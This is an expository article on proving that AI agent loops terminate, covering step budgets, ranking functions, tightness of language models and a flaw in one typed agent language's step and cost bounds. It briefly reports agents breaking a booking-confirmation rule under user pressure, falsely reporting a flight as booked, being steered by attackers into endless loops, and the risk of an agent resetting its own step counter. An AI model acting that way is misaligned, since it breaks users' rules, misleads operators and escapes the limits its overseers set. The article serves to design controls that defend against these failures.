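# Guaranteed termination of AI agent loops when the model may output anything

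## The agent loop and the assumption that a model may output anything

An AI agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly, carries out the actions the model requests and sends the results back to it. A single call to a language model only takes in text and returns text. The loop lets the model search files, run commands or change a booking. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026) surveyed 70 open-source agent projects and found this pattern in 42 of them.

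The simplest agent loop ends when the model returns a reply that requests no further action. The model usually returns such a reply, but nothing guarantees that it will. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the coding agent Devin could not complete a deployment task. Devin had no halting condition, and it looped for more than a day, using compute and paid model calls without producing a result.

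An agent loop is guaranteed to terminate if it ends after finitely many passes, whatever the model returns. Computer scientists have long had methods for proving that ordinary programs halt, but an agent loop is harder because nobody can predict the model's behaviour by reading its code. One way around this is to assume nothing about the model's output and rely only on the surrounding program to ensure that the loop ends.

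### The basic loop

Eight lines of pseudocode are enough:

```
history = [instructions, task]
while true:
    reply = model(history)
    append reply to history
    if reply requests no tool:
        return reply
    for each call requested in reply:
        append result of run(call) to history
```

OpenAI's Codex, a command-line coding agent, runs a loop of this form. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a user's request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model first asks to run `cat README.md`, which prints the file. Codex runs the command, appends the output to the history and calls the model again. The model needs to make at least one more tool request, to write the diagram into the file, and Codex handles it the same way. The model then replies with only a message telling the user that the diagram is in place, so the test on line 5 succeeds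 and the loop returns. The shortest such run takes three model calls and two tool calls.

The *scaffold* is the ordinary program that runs these lines. It calls the model, executes what the reply requests and keeps any counters. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) calls this program the "harness" and uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions the model works from, while Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. A *tool call* is a model output that the scaffold interprets as a request to run a function, a command or another agent. The model produces only the text of the request. The *history* is the growing record of instructions, replies and tool results. The scaffold sends it with every call because the model has no memory between calls.

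A *step* is one pass through the loop, with one model call and the actions it requests. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) divides a step into seven phases: think, parse, route, invoke, observe, update and check. The model does the first, and the scaffold then extracts an action from the text, looks up the matching tool, runs it, formats the result, writes to memory and checks whether to halt. Products define a "turn" differently, which matters when setting a limit. In Codex, a turn lasts from the user's message to the final reply and may contain hundreds of tool calls, whereas *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a Python library in which a turn is a single model call.

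Nothing in the eight lines caps the number of steps, so a cap has to be added to the scaffold. The simplest is a *step budget*, a fixed maximum number of passes. A *fuel counter* is a finite stock of units, such as money or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Each operation uses up some of the stock, and execution stops when none is left. A *timeout* limits the elapsed time of one call or of a whole run. The most general device is a *ranking function*, which assigns each program state a value in a well-founded order (one with no infinite descending sequence), such as the natural numbers. If the value falls at every step, the loop must end. The most familiar ranking function is the number of steps remaining in a budget.

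The context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call, does not necessarily limit how long the loop can run. When the history passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues.

### The arbitrary-output assumption

Let *O* be the set of all strings of at most *L* tokens from a finite vocabulary, where *L* is the fixed maximum reply length. Under the arbitrary-output assumption, the next model call may return any string in *O* after any history, so two calls with the same history may return different strings. The assumption includes no probabilities. A claim about the loop therefore holds under the assumption only if it holds for every infinite sequence *o*₁, *o*₂, *o*₃, … of strings in *O*.

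*O* is finite, but this helps little in practice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and replies of up to 1,000 tokens, *O* has more than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ members. The server that runs the model enforces the maximum length by cutting off replies at *L* tokens, so the assumption depends on that software working correctly.

People more commonly describe a language model as a probability distribution. Given a history *h*, the model assigns each possible reply *o* a probability *P*(*o* | *h*), and the server samples a reply from this distribution. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) uses this description to build a small programming language for agents, so its main security theorem is about probabilities. People who measure agents also use probabilities. Anthropic, for example, describes an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts and so has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times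 in a row.

If the model ends the run with probability at least *p* > 0 at each step, whatever the history, the bare loop terminates with probability one, even though the scaffold contains no limit. The chance that the loop is still running after *n* steps is at most (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.1, this is at most about half a percent after 50 steps, and the expected number of steps is at most ten. These bounds depend on the value of *p* and on it holding for every history, including one in which the same command has already failed forty times. Under the arbitrary-output assumption, the model may request `cat README.md` forever, so any guarantee of termination must come from the scaffold.

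The two views connect in one direction, because a bound that holds for every sequence of replies also holds with certainty under any distribution over those sequences. The interpreter that Garby and colleagues wrote for their language is an example. It treats the model as an oracle, a black box that supplies each reply. Once the oracle is fixed, the interpreter is an ordinary deterministic program that runs on a fuel counter, so only the choice of oracle is random. If a fuel limit stops the program for every oracle, the program stops regardless of the distribution.

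### Reasons for assuming so little

A step counter needs no specification of what the language model does or of what the agent ought to do. A proof about a component normally starts from a specification of what the component does, but a language model has no usable one. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) points out that the output depends on the model's weights, the prompt and the state of the decoding process, and that analysers for programming languages can extract nothing useful from these. Specifying what an agent ought to do is also hard. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a review of 38 studies, identifies specification as the bottleneck. It reports that on one benchmark, language models kept the meaning in only 24.8% to 34.2% of their translations from plain language into a formal planning language.

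*BEAVER* (2025) makes some progress on the first difficulty. It notes that researchers generally consider sound verification of language models infeasible because of their size, then presents a method that computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that a model's response to a prompt has a given property. The method applies to models whose weights are open. It is still far from bounding *p* for all histories, because it covers one response to one prompt, while an agent loop sends a new prompt at every step, partly made up of tool results that nobody has seen in advance.

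Hostile inputs are a second reason to assume that a model may output anything. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who cannot change the agent's code or configuration but can send it prompts, documents, web addresses and error conditions that steer the model into repeating itself. Such an attacker writes part of the history, so a probability estimated on friendly histories is weak evidence about what would happen on histories an attacker would choose.

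An agent can also break its rules when no one is attacking it. Sikaroudi tested a customer-service agent on 50 airline tasks under a policy that requires an explicit "yes" from the customer before any change to a booking. When the simulated customers cooperated, the agent running on Claude Haiku 5.5 broke the rule in none of the 50 tasks. Sikaroudi then told the simulated customers to push back once, with words like "just do it and stop asking". The same agent made changes without a "yes" in 29 of 128 runs, and a version running on gpt-4.1 did so in 13 of 50. An estimate based only on the cooperative conversations would have put the failure rate near zero. A modified scaffold that withheld the booking tools until a simple keyword test detected a "yes" had no violations with either model. Its design made violations impossible, at least under that test's definition of a "yes".

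The third reason, a practical one, is that operators replace models, often without changing much else. Codex can send its requests to any endpoint that implements the right interface, and Hugging Face lists agent products that let users plug in any model. Anthropic describes well-prepared teams moving to a new model in days. A termination proof that doesn't rely on any property of the model still holds after such a change, whereas a measured stopping probability has to be measured again.

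### What the assumption throws away

Assuming that a model may output anything means ignoring everything known about how models behave. A loop with a budget of 100 steps gets the same bound, 100, whether the model typically finishes in three steps or never finishes. The assumption therefore doesn't help in choosing the budget or estimating what a run usually costs. It also means spending effort on behaviour that may be rare. For example, when Sikaroudi's scaffold withheld the booking tools, the model tried to make an unconfirmed change only once in the first full run of pressured conversations.

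More seriously, we can't prove that anything good will happen if it depends on the model. For example, the model may start with an empty reply, which requests no tool, so the loop ends at once with the task untouched. For its protocols, Sikaroudi's library checks that every state the agent can reach has a legal route to an outcome, whatever the model and the tools do, but it cannot check that the model will take that route.

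Checking the model's output externally recovers some of the guarantees lost by assuming the model may output anything. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) describes the standard arrangement in program verification, in which a model proposes a proof step or an invariant and a separate verifier accepts or rejects it, so the correctness argument does not depend on the model. But for many questions, such as whether an external parser is safe, no verifier is available. This limitation affects termination unusually little, because the scaffold can always check whether a counter has reached its maximum.

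### How far recent work goes

Verification papers from 2026 differ in how strongly they assume that a model may output anything. Metere states the assumption most bluntly, treating the model as an "adversarial non-deterministic oracle" and searching for violations over every tool call it might emit. Metere's only assumption about the model's side is that the scaffold can intercept each call before it takes effect. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) proves that a drafting loop halts within a fixed number of rounds for any sequence of drafts, including adversarial ones. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) apply the same distrust to claims of success. None of their conditions for counting a task as done uses the model's own report that it has finished.

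Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, assume slightly more. They treat model calls, tool calls and human decisions as opaque functions whose results must have the declared type, so a function declared to return true or false must return one of the two. Under this assumption, they prove that a group of agents exchanging messages never deadlocks, with every step checked by the proof assistant Lean. This does not guarantee termination, because their language contains a loop that one agent chooses to continue or leave, with no cap on the number of rounds.

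Some authors treat the model's output as probabilistic and still put the limit in the program. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that if each control decision is a sample with some chance of error, a better model lowers the error per step without removing it, and the errors accumulate over a long enough run. In its design, the program sets the maximum number of steps and the model makes the decisions within each step. For termination, much of the disagreement about how to describe the model therefore makes no difference to the engineering.

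### Three senses of "it stops"

A step budget can guarantee that an agent loop ends only if every call to the model or a tool returns. If an agent with a budget of 20 steps runs a command in step 7 that waits for keyboard input, and none comes, the counter stays at 7 and never reaches 20. In Liu's termination theorem, the loop ends within *n* passes "assuming each oracle call" terminates, where oracle calls include calls to both models and tools.

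The loop may run forever even if every call returns within a second, and a step budget prevents this.

Work that the loop started can also continue after the loop ends. The shell tool in Codex starts new processes on the user's machine, and an agent may call a sub-agent that calls others in turn. If step 3 started a web server in the background, the server can still be running after the loop has returned. A timeout that makes the scaffold stop waiting for a call does not necessarily stop the work the call started.

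A run can end without the task being done. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent can end its run by reporting that the flight is booked when the database holds no reservation.

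## Why a guarantee of stopping must come from the scaffold

In several widely used agent frameworks, the model's own output decides when the loop ends. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) compared the source of the stop signal in 17 frameworks, chosen to cover the field rather than at random. The OpenAI Agents SDK and the Claude Agent SDK run until the model replies without a tool call. Hugging Face's smolagents and Google's ADK give the model a tool to call when it has finished. Some frameworks also count steps and stop at a maximum. Hou and colleagues note a warning in LangChain's documentation that switching off its step counter may cause infinite loops. A short argument proves the warning correct for every loop that only the model can end.

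### A run that never ends

A *configuration* consists of the history, the counters and all other variables that the scaffold keeps between steps. We write *c* → *c*′ if some reply in *O*, together with some results from the tools it calls, takes the loop from configuration *c* to configuration *c*′ in one step. Files and websites are outside the configuration and affect the scaffold only through tool results. A configuration is final if the loop has returned. A run is a sequence *c*₀ → *c*₁ → *c*₂ → … that starts from the initial configuration and either ends at a final one or continues forever. *Methods and Logics for Proving Programs* (Cousot, 1990) likewise describes the executions of ordinary programs as finite or infinite traces. A program terminates if it has no infinite trace.

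In the eight-line loop, let *a* be the reply that requests `cat README.md`. Under the arbitrary-output assumption, the model may return *a* after any history. Each time it does, the scaffold runs the command and calls the model again, because the reply requests a tool. The model may then return *a* again, so by induction the sequence *a*, *a*, *a*, … produces a run that never ends. So does any other endless sequence of tool requests, even if every request is sensible.

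The argument extends to any scaffold. If a loop terminates for all outputs, it must be able to reach a configuration where the scaffold ends it whatever the model replies and whatever the tools return. Otherwise, every configuration would allow some reply and tool result that kept the loop going, and a run that received these at each step would never end. In a loop with a budget of 100 steps, the scaffold forces a stop at step 100, whatever the model has just returned.

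Changing how the model signals that it has finished does not guarantee that the loop stops. If the model must call a `final_answer` tool, the loop runs forever when the model never calls it. If the scaffold accepts only replies of a certain type, the loop can still run forever as long as one permitted value continues it, because the model can return that value every time. An instruction in the prompt to stop after ten steps may work very well in practice, but it changes only how likely the replies are, so an infinite run remains possible.

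### Ranking functions

A step budget is one way to rule out infinite runs, and every other way also gives the loop a ranking function. The loop terminates for all outputs exactly when it has such a function, meaning a function *f* from its reachable configurations to a well-founded order such that *f*(*c*′) < *f*(*c*) whenever *c* → *c*′.

One half of the proof shows that the loop always stops if such an *f* exists. If the loop had an infinite run *c*₀ → *c*₁ → *c*₂ → …, then *f*(*c*₀) > *f*(*c*₁) > *f*(*c*₂) > … would be an infinite descending sequence, and a well-founded order has none.

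For the other half, suppose that every run from *c*₀ ends. Let configuration *d* be below configuration *c* if the loop can get from *c* to *d* in one or more steps. If this order had an infinite descending sequence, joining the steps between its successive configurations would give an infinite run. The loop can reach the first of these configurations from *c*₀, so there would also be an infinite run from *c*₀, which contradicts the supposition. The order is therefore well-founded, and *f* can map each configuration to itself.

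That choice of *f* is correct but not very informative. Cousot's construction turns it into a number. Final configurations get rank 0, and every other configuration gets the smallest rank greater than the ranks of all its successors. When the ranks are natural numbers, the rank of a configuration is the largest number of steps the loop could still take from it.

The arrow in *c* → *c*′ covers every reply the model might give. A person checking a scaffold therefore only has to confirm that the chosen quantity falls on every path through the code in a single pass of the loop, and doesn't have to consider long sequences of replies.

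Alan Turing used this method in a three-page paper he presented in June 1949, on how to check a program that computes factorials by repeated addition. *A large routine* (Wiedijk, 2016) describes how he used invariants (facts that stay true throughout) to show that the answer is right, and a falling quantity to show that the program stops. *Termination*, a set of lecture slides, gives that quantity as a pair of numbers, one for each of the program's two nested loops.

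Floyd's *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967) put the method in general form. Floyd attached a function of the program's variables to each connection in the program's flowchart. Each function takes values in a well-ordered set, and every command must lower the value. This proves that the whole program terminates by checking its commands one at a time. Floyd noted that the most obvious function is the number of steps left or an upper bound on it. Floyd traced the idea to Alan Perlis and Saul Gorn, and it may have first appeared in an unpublished paper by Gorn.

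To apply this to an agent loop, a developer can replace `while true` with `while k > 0`, start *k* at 100 and subtract one at the top of each pass. The value of *k* is a ranking function because the subtraction happens before the scaffold sees the reply. The proof in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* has this form. The paper's loop also has more elaborate tests for stopping, but the proof uses only a round counter and a failsafe clause that no other setting can switch off.

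A similar counter appears in *Paying logical conscience-money to the fair demon* (Dijkstra, 1977). Dijkstra's theory of programs gave a meaning only to programs that are sure to terminate, so it did not cover loops that might not terminate. Dijkstra added a variable *t* that falls by one on each pass and let the loop continue only while *t* is positive, which ensures that the new loop always ends. If it ends with *t* still above zero, the original loop's exit condition must have been met.

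The same inference works for agents. If a run ends with budget left over, the model ended it by sending a reply that requested no tool. If no budget is left, the counter alone can't show whether the model finished on the last permitted step or the scaffold cut it off, so the scaffold should separately record why the run ended. The counter doesn't show that the task is done in either case. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* therefore treats hard limits as a backstop and not as evidence of completion.

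### What the model must not be able to change

The proof requires *f*(*c*′) < *f*(*c*) for every reply, so nothing the model returns may raise the ranked quantity. This requirement is easy to break in practice, and a single reply that resets the counter voids the guarantee.

Suppose a scaffold offers a tool called `request_more_steps` that adds ten to the budget. A sensible model would rarely use it, but the arbitrary-output assumption allows the model to call it at every step, so the run may never end. If the scaffold grants at most three extensions, the run must stop, because the number of extensions left can only fall. The proof then has to rank the extensions left and the steps left together, as it does for workflow graphs with a limited number of repairs.

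The guarantee also depends on where the scaffold stores the counter *k*. If *k* is in a file that the agent's shell tool can write to, the model can change it without any special tool. An agent that can stop and restart its own scaffold can also reset *k* if the scaffold restarts with a full budget. Even if the agent can't change *k*, an outer script may relaunch the agent whenever it exits without success. Each launch is limited to 100 steps, but the number of launches is unlimited. The proof still holds for the inner loop, but it doesn't limit how many times the outer loop runs or how much money it spends.

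A simple defence is to keep the counter in the memory of a process that the agent's tools cannot reach, and to write no code that increases it. The proof also assumes that each pass finishes, which requires every model call and tool call to return.

### The budget inside every terminating loop

A scaffold may terminate for all outputs even if nobody wrote a counter into it. If there are finitely many possible replies and tool results, such a loop still has a fixed maximum number of steps from each starting configuration.

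This follows from König's lemma. Suppose a tree has infinitely many nodes, but each node has only finitely many children. The root's children divide the remaining nodes among them, so at least one child has infinitely many nodes below it. The same reasoning applies to that child, and repeating it at each level gives an infinite path. So if every node has finitely many children and no path is infinite, the tree is finite.

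The lemma applies to the tree of everything the loop could do from *c*₀, with a branch for each combination of reply and tool results. The set *O* is finite, and a scaffold can make the set of tool results finite too by cutting each result off at a maximum length. Each node then has finitely many children. If the loop always ends, no path is infinite, so by the lemma the tree is finite and its longest path has some length *N*. The scaffold therefore behaves as it would with an explicit budget of *N* steps, because such a budget would never cut a run short.

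The lemma proves that *N* exists without giving its value, which may be extremely large. For example, a scaffold with no counter might reasonably try to catch a stuck agent by stopping when the model repeats an earlier reply word for word. This scaffold terminates for all outputs, because the model must eventually run out of new replies. The ranking function is the number of strings in *O* that the model has not yet used. The hidden budget is one more than the size of *O*, which in the earlier example was over 10⁵⁰⁰⁰. A model could keep the loop running for longer than the universe has existed by numbering its requests so that no two are identical.

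A proof that an agent loop terminates is worth little to an operator unless it also establishes a maximum number of steps, and that maximum is low enough for the operator to afford.

### Loops that always end but have no maximum

The argument from König's lemma fails if a tool can return infinitely many different results. Suppose the first step calls a tool that may return any natural number *n*, and the scaffold then runs the loop for exactly *n* more steps. The loop always ends, but no maximum number of steps can be set before the tool returns, because for any proposed maximum *N* the tool might return *N* + 1.

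The equivalence still holds, so the loop must have a ranking function. After the tool has returned *n*, the rank is *n*. The starting configuration must therefore have a rank greater than every natural number. The ordinals extend the natural numbers to include such values, and the first of these is called ω. A falling sequence that starts at *n* has at most *n* + 1 members. One that starts at ω must drop to a natural number at its second member, so it is also finite, although there is no longest such sequence.

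In *On weak and strong termination*, Dijkstra (1982) defines a program as weakly terminating if it cannot run forever, and strongly terminating if it also finishes within a bound fixed at the start. In his example, each pass either lowers a counter *x* by one and sets a second counter *y* to any natural number, or lowers *y* by one. When *x* starts above zero, the program terminates weakly but not strongly. Filliâtre, in *An example from EWD 673*, wrote a close variant for the verification tool Why3, with the pair (*x*, *y*) as the decreasing quantity.

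Dijkstra also proved a converse. If a program terminates weakly but not strongly, adding a counter for its steps turns it into a way to pick an arbitrary natural number, because the final count can be arbitrarily large. An agent loop that always ends but has no maximum number of steps must therefore contain a source of unlimited choice. That source has to be a tool whose results have no size limit, because a model's reply of at most *L* tokens can express only finitely many numbers.

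The distinction is less sharp on real machines. If the scaffold stores *n* as an ordinary signed 64-bit integer, the loop does have a maximum, of about 9.2 × 10¹⁸ steps. At one step per second, that many steps would take roughly 290 billion years, so the limit doesn't help the operator. Running the loop for *n* steps or 200, whichever is smaller, fixes this. Dijkstra thought programmers had little reason to use unbounded choice, and that seems right for agents. The ordinals are useful mainly for understanding what has gone wrong when a scaffold takes its loop count from a tool.

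### If the model usually stops

An engineer may object that infinite runs are not a realistic concern. Nobody has seen a model request `cat README.md` forever, and a real model has some chance of finishing at each step. If that chance is at least 0.05 after every history, the run ends with probability one, and by the earlier bound of (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the probability that it is still going after 100 steps is at most about 0.6%.

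The objection is valid, but even a 0.6% chance of running past 100 steps matters for a service with many users. Out of a million runs, we could expect up to about 5,900 to go past 100 steps and up to about 35 to go past 200. Ending with probability one also does not limit how long a run can be. If each further request has a positive probability, so does a run of any given length.

If the probability of stopping is at least 0.05 at each step, fewer than one run in four million gets past 300 steps, so a budget of 300 steps almost never interrupts a run. If that assumption is false, only the budget guarantees that the run ends. An operator therefore seems to gain little by relying on the probability alone.

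The assumption could well be false, and merely having some positive chance of stopping at each step isn't enough to replace it. Suppose the chance is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, so that at step *k* it is 1/(*k* + 1)². The probability of surviving *n* steps is the product

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16) ⋯ (1 − 1/(*n* + 1)²).

Each factor 1 − 1/*m*² equals (*m* − 1)(*m* + 1)/*m*², so most terms cancel in the product, leaving (*n* + 2)/(2*n* + 2). The product is 3/4 after one step and about 0.55 after ten, and it approaches 1/2 as *n* grows. The loop therefore runs forever with probability 1/2, even though it could stop at any step.

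In this example, about 45% of runs end within the first ten steps, and more than nine in ten of the remaining runs will never stop. Someone who watched only those ten steps might well conclude that the remaining runs were just slower.

*A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether generated text ends with probability one, and the same mathematics applies to the steps of a loop. Let *p*ₜ be the probability of stopping at step *t*, given that the loop has not stopped earlier. If no *p*ₜ equals one, the loop ends with probability one exactly when the sum *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + … is infinite. The sum 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … is only about 0.64, so a loop with those stopping probabilities may never end. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … is infinite, so a loop with those probabilities ends with probability one. But its chance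 of surviving *n* steps is 1/(*n* + 1), which shrinks so slowly that the expected number of steps is infinite, as is the expected bill for an operator who pays by the step.

It is an empirical question whether a real agent becomes less likely to stop as a run gets longer. This seems plausible for a stuck agent, because its history fills up with examples of the model trying again.

### Whether language models end their own text

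Researchers have studied the same problem inside a single reply. A language model produces text one token at a time and stops when it produces a special end token. If the chance of the end token falls too quickly, the text may go on forever. Du and colleagues call a model *tight* if its text ends with probability one. They construct a small recurrent network, an older type of language model, whose text ends with a probability of only about 0.70 even though the end token always has a positive probability.

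Nearly all current language models are transformers, and Du and colleagues prove that every transformer with a fixed number of layers is tight. The network's internal values stay within a bounded region however long the text gets, so the probability of the end token never falls below some positive constant. The textbook *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) shows more generally that a language model is tight if the probability of the end token has a lower bound that depends only on the length of the text so far, and these bounds sum to infinity.

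This result strengthens the objection. The constant bound applies to the first token of a reply, so after any history the model has at least some fixed chance of producing the end token immediately. If it does, the reply is empty and requests no tool, so the loop ends. Even the bare eight-line loop therefore ends with probability one, provided that the model is a transformer, the arithmetic is exact and the server samples from the model's full distribution.

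But the constant may be tiny. If it were one in ten trillion, the guaranteed bound on the expected run length would be ten trillion steps, or more than 300,000 years at one step per second. An empty reply is also a poor way to end a run.

The third condition, sampling from the full distribution, often fails as well, because many systems discard unlikely tokens before choosing the next one. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, top-*k* sampling chooses among the *k* most likely, and nucleus sampling chooses from the smallest group of likely tokens whose total probability passes a threshold. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, proved that any of these methods can turn a model that ends with probability one into a system that never ends. They built a network that always ranks the end token last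 but keeps its probability above a fixed constant, so full sampling eventually picks it, while a method that discards even the single least likely token never does.

They then tested whether this happens with trained models. They gave recurrent networks the first ten tokens of passages from Wikipedia and counted a continuation as unfinished if it reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the longest training sequence. Sampling from the full distribution left none unfinished. Greedy decoding left about 12% unfinished with one type of network and 1.5% with another, while nucleus sampling left at most about 0.1%. With a small version of GPT-2, a transformer from 2019, greedy decoding left 37.91% unfinished at a lower limit of 500 tokens. A continuation that reaches 500 tokens might still end later, and the rate for GPT-2 doesn't predict the rate for models in 2026. But the theorem applies regardless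 of the model's age, and it also applies to an agent loop, where the discarded tokens may include the first token of every reply that would have ended the run.

Welleck and colleagues tested two repairs. One keeps the end token among the candidates at every position. The other changes the model so that the probability of the end token keeps rising as the text grows. With GPT-2, the second repair cut the share of unfinished texts to zero but made the model worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity from 20.92 to 27.25 (lower is better). Servers that run language models use a cruder solution and stop each reply at *L* tokens, so even for a single reply the guarantee comes from a counter in ordinary software.

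### Fairness

Computer scientists who study parallel programs can also rule out unwanted infinite runs without using numerical probabilities, by assuming that the scheduler, the software that decides which process runs next, is fair. Under weak fairness, an action that remains possible from some point on must eventually happen. Under strong fairness, an action that is possible infinitely often must eventually happen, even if it is sometimes impossible in between.

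Cousot's example has two processes. The first repeats an empty instruction for as long as a variable *X* is true, and the second sets *X* to false. If the scheduler never runs the second process, the first one loops forever. Weak fairness rules out such a schedule, so the program terminates.

Weak fairness can also be applied to an agent loop if sending a reply with no tool request counts as an action, but for the bare loop this amounts to assuming that the loop ends. The action is available at every step, so weak fairness requires the model to take it eventually, and taking it ends the loop.

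Fairness is easier to justify for an operating system than for a language model. Engineers write the scheduler and can make it fair, for instance by giving each process a turn, but nobody writes a model's choices that way.

Fairness also puts no upper limit on how long the program can run. If the first process in Cousot's example adds one to a number *N* on each pass, *N* can have any finite value when the program stops. The fairness assumption thus introduces unlimited choice even though each step has only two possible outcomes. An ordinary ranking function no longer exists either, because the transitions still allow the unfair infinite run. One repair, which Cousot credits to Krzysztof Apt and Ernst-Rüdiger Olderog, builds the scheduler into the program by giving each process a number that limits its steps in each round. A process that has used up its steps must wait until the next round.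 The proof therefore uses counters again, but their starting values are unknown.

Dijkstra objected that fairness is a meaningless requirement because nobody can verify it by observing a system for a finite time. Leslie Lamport replied in *EWD 1013*, a parody written as an early draft of Dijkstra's paper, that the same argument applies to termination. Lamport is right, and this matters for monitoring agents. A log of 10,000 steps doesn't refute the claim that an agent will eventually stop, but step 101 is enough to refute the claim that it stops within 100 steps. Operators can therefore test and enforce a stated maximum, but not a promise that the run will eventually end.

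### Why the halting problem is no obstacle

The halting problem is to decide, given any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. No program can do this correctly in all cases, but this well-known theorem does not rule out proofs like the ones above.

*Did Turing Prove the Undecidability of the Halting Problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the usual proof. Suppose a program could decide whether any given program halts on a given input. We could then use it to write a program *q* that takes a program *p* as input and checks whether *p* halts when given its own text. If *p* would halt, *q* goes into an infinite loop, and if *p* would not, *q* halts. When *q* is given its own text, it therefore halts exactly when it doesn't halt, which is impossible.

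Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument for the halting theorem in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. People usually credit the theorem to Turing's 1936 paper, though Hamkins and Nenu point out that the paper never mentions halting and that Turing's machines were meant to run forever. They still consider it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, because the paper proved that closely related problems are undecidable.

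The halting theorem rules out a single method that can decide, for all programs, whether they halt. It's still possible to prove that a particular program halts, and this is easy for a loop that counts down from 100. The person who writes a scaffold also chooses the program, so if they can't prove that one version terminates, they can write another with a counter that makes the proof easy. People who analyse scaffolds written by others have a harder job, because any automatic checker must sometimes give a wrong answer or none.

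The halting problem affects the agent's tools. If a model outputs a script for the scaffold to run, the scaffold has no general way to tell in advance whether the script will finish, so it can only limit how long the script runs.

A budget also limits what an agent can do. Floyd pointed out in 1967 that some useful programs, such as one that searches for proofs, can't be guaranteed to terminate without losing power. Consider an agent that tries every possible proof of a mathematical statement in turn and stops when one works. It will find a proof if one exists, but otherwise it may search forever. Suppose the scaffold could calculate from each statement a budget large enough to find a proof whenever one exists. Running out of budget would then show that the statement has no proof, so the scaffold could decide which statements are provable. No method can do this for theories as rich as ordinary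 arithmetic. So whatever rule the scaffold uses to set its budget, the agent will give up on some statements that it would have proved with more steps.

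## A step limit written into a typed language for agents

Most programming languages accept an agent loop without a counter, so a developer who writes loops by hand has to remember to add one to each. Liu's λ_A, a small language for agents published in April 2026, instead builds a step limit into the loop. It extends the simply typed lambda calculus, a minimal language consisting only of functions. Every program in that calculus terminates because it has no general way to write a loop. λ_A adds calls to models and tools, a memory, random choice and a loop construct written fixₙ, where *n* is the step limit.

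### How the loop runs

A loop in λ_A has a body *e* and a current value *v*, such as the text that the model will read next. The body is a function with two inputs: the current value, and another function that starts a further pass when the body calls it. Two rules define how the loop runs:

fix₀ *e* *v* → *v*

fixₙ *e* *v* → *e* (λ*x*. fixₙ₋₁ *e* *x*) *v*, for *n* > 0

The notation λ*x*. … means "the function that takes *x* and returns …". When the limit is zero, the loop returns the current value without running the body. When the limit is above zero, the loop runs the body and gives it a copy of the same loop with the limit lowered by one. Each use of this rule is an *unfolding*. In pseudocode, with the name `again` for the function that starts another pass, the two rules are:

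```
loop(n, body, v):
    if n == 0:
        return v
    again = the function that takes x and returns loop(n - 1, body, x)
    return body(again, v)
```

For an ordinary agent, the body sends the current value to the model. If the reply requests a tool, the body runs the tool and passes the result to `again`. Otherwise, it returns the reply. The shortest version of the README task takes three model calls, so it needs a limit of at least 3. The model's reply determines whether the body calls `again`, but it cannot raise *n*.

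By Liu's termination theorem, any body and starting value lead to at most *n* unfoldings, assuming that every call returns. A corollary covers the common type of agent that alternates between model calls and tools. If such an agent's configuration sets `maxSteps` to *n*, the agent stops within *n* passes even if the model never calls the tool for ending the run. The proof is by induction on *n* and does not depend on what the model returns, so the bound holds under the arbitrary-output assumption.

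A second theorem limits the cost of a run to *n* × *c*, where *c* is the price of the most expensive call. With 20 steps and model calls at $0.01 each, an operator can calculate before running the agent that it will cost at most $0.20. Calls get more expensive as the history grows, so *c* has to be the highest price any call could reach.

The cost proof assumes at most one paid call per pass, but the loop body makes two, one to the model and one to a tool. The $0.20 limit is correct if tools are free. When Liu later compared the bound with real runs, the predictions for tool-using agents allowed two calls per pass, which doubles the limit to $0.40.

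### A body that continues twice

Liu's termination proof depends on the loop body calling `again` "at most once per unfolding", a condition that the theorem doesn't mention. The induction step uses this condition to bound the total at 1 + (*n* − 1) = *n*. But the typing rule for loops only requires `again` to take and return values of the right type, such as text, and doesn't limit how many times the body calls it.

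Consider a body that calls the model once and `again` twice:

```
body(again, x):
    return again(again(model(x)))
```

If `again` takes text and returns text, so does this loop, so it appears to satisfy the printed typing rule. Let *M*(*n*) be the number of model calls it makes with limit *n*. With limit 0 it makes none. With a higher limit it makes one call itself, and each use of `again` runs a full loop with limit *n* − 1, so

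*M*(*n*) = 1 + 2*M*(*n* − 1) = 2ⁿ − 1.

A limit of 3 gives 7 calls, a limit of 10 gives 1,023, and a limit of 20 gives 1,048,575. At $0.01 per call, the run with a limit of 20 would cost about $10,486, but the stated maximum is $0.20. At two seconds per call, roughly the delay that Liu assumes elsewhere, it would take 24 days. This happens even if the model works as intended, because the body continues twice whatever the replies contain.

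The loop still ends. Its ranking function is the sum of 2ᵏ − 1 over all the loops that have not yet started, where *k* is each loop's limit. Each unfolding replaces one term, 2ᵏ − 1, with two terms of 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1, which lowers the sum by one. A developer who sets the limit to 20 therefore allows up to 2²⁰ − 1 unfoldings, which is over a million.

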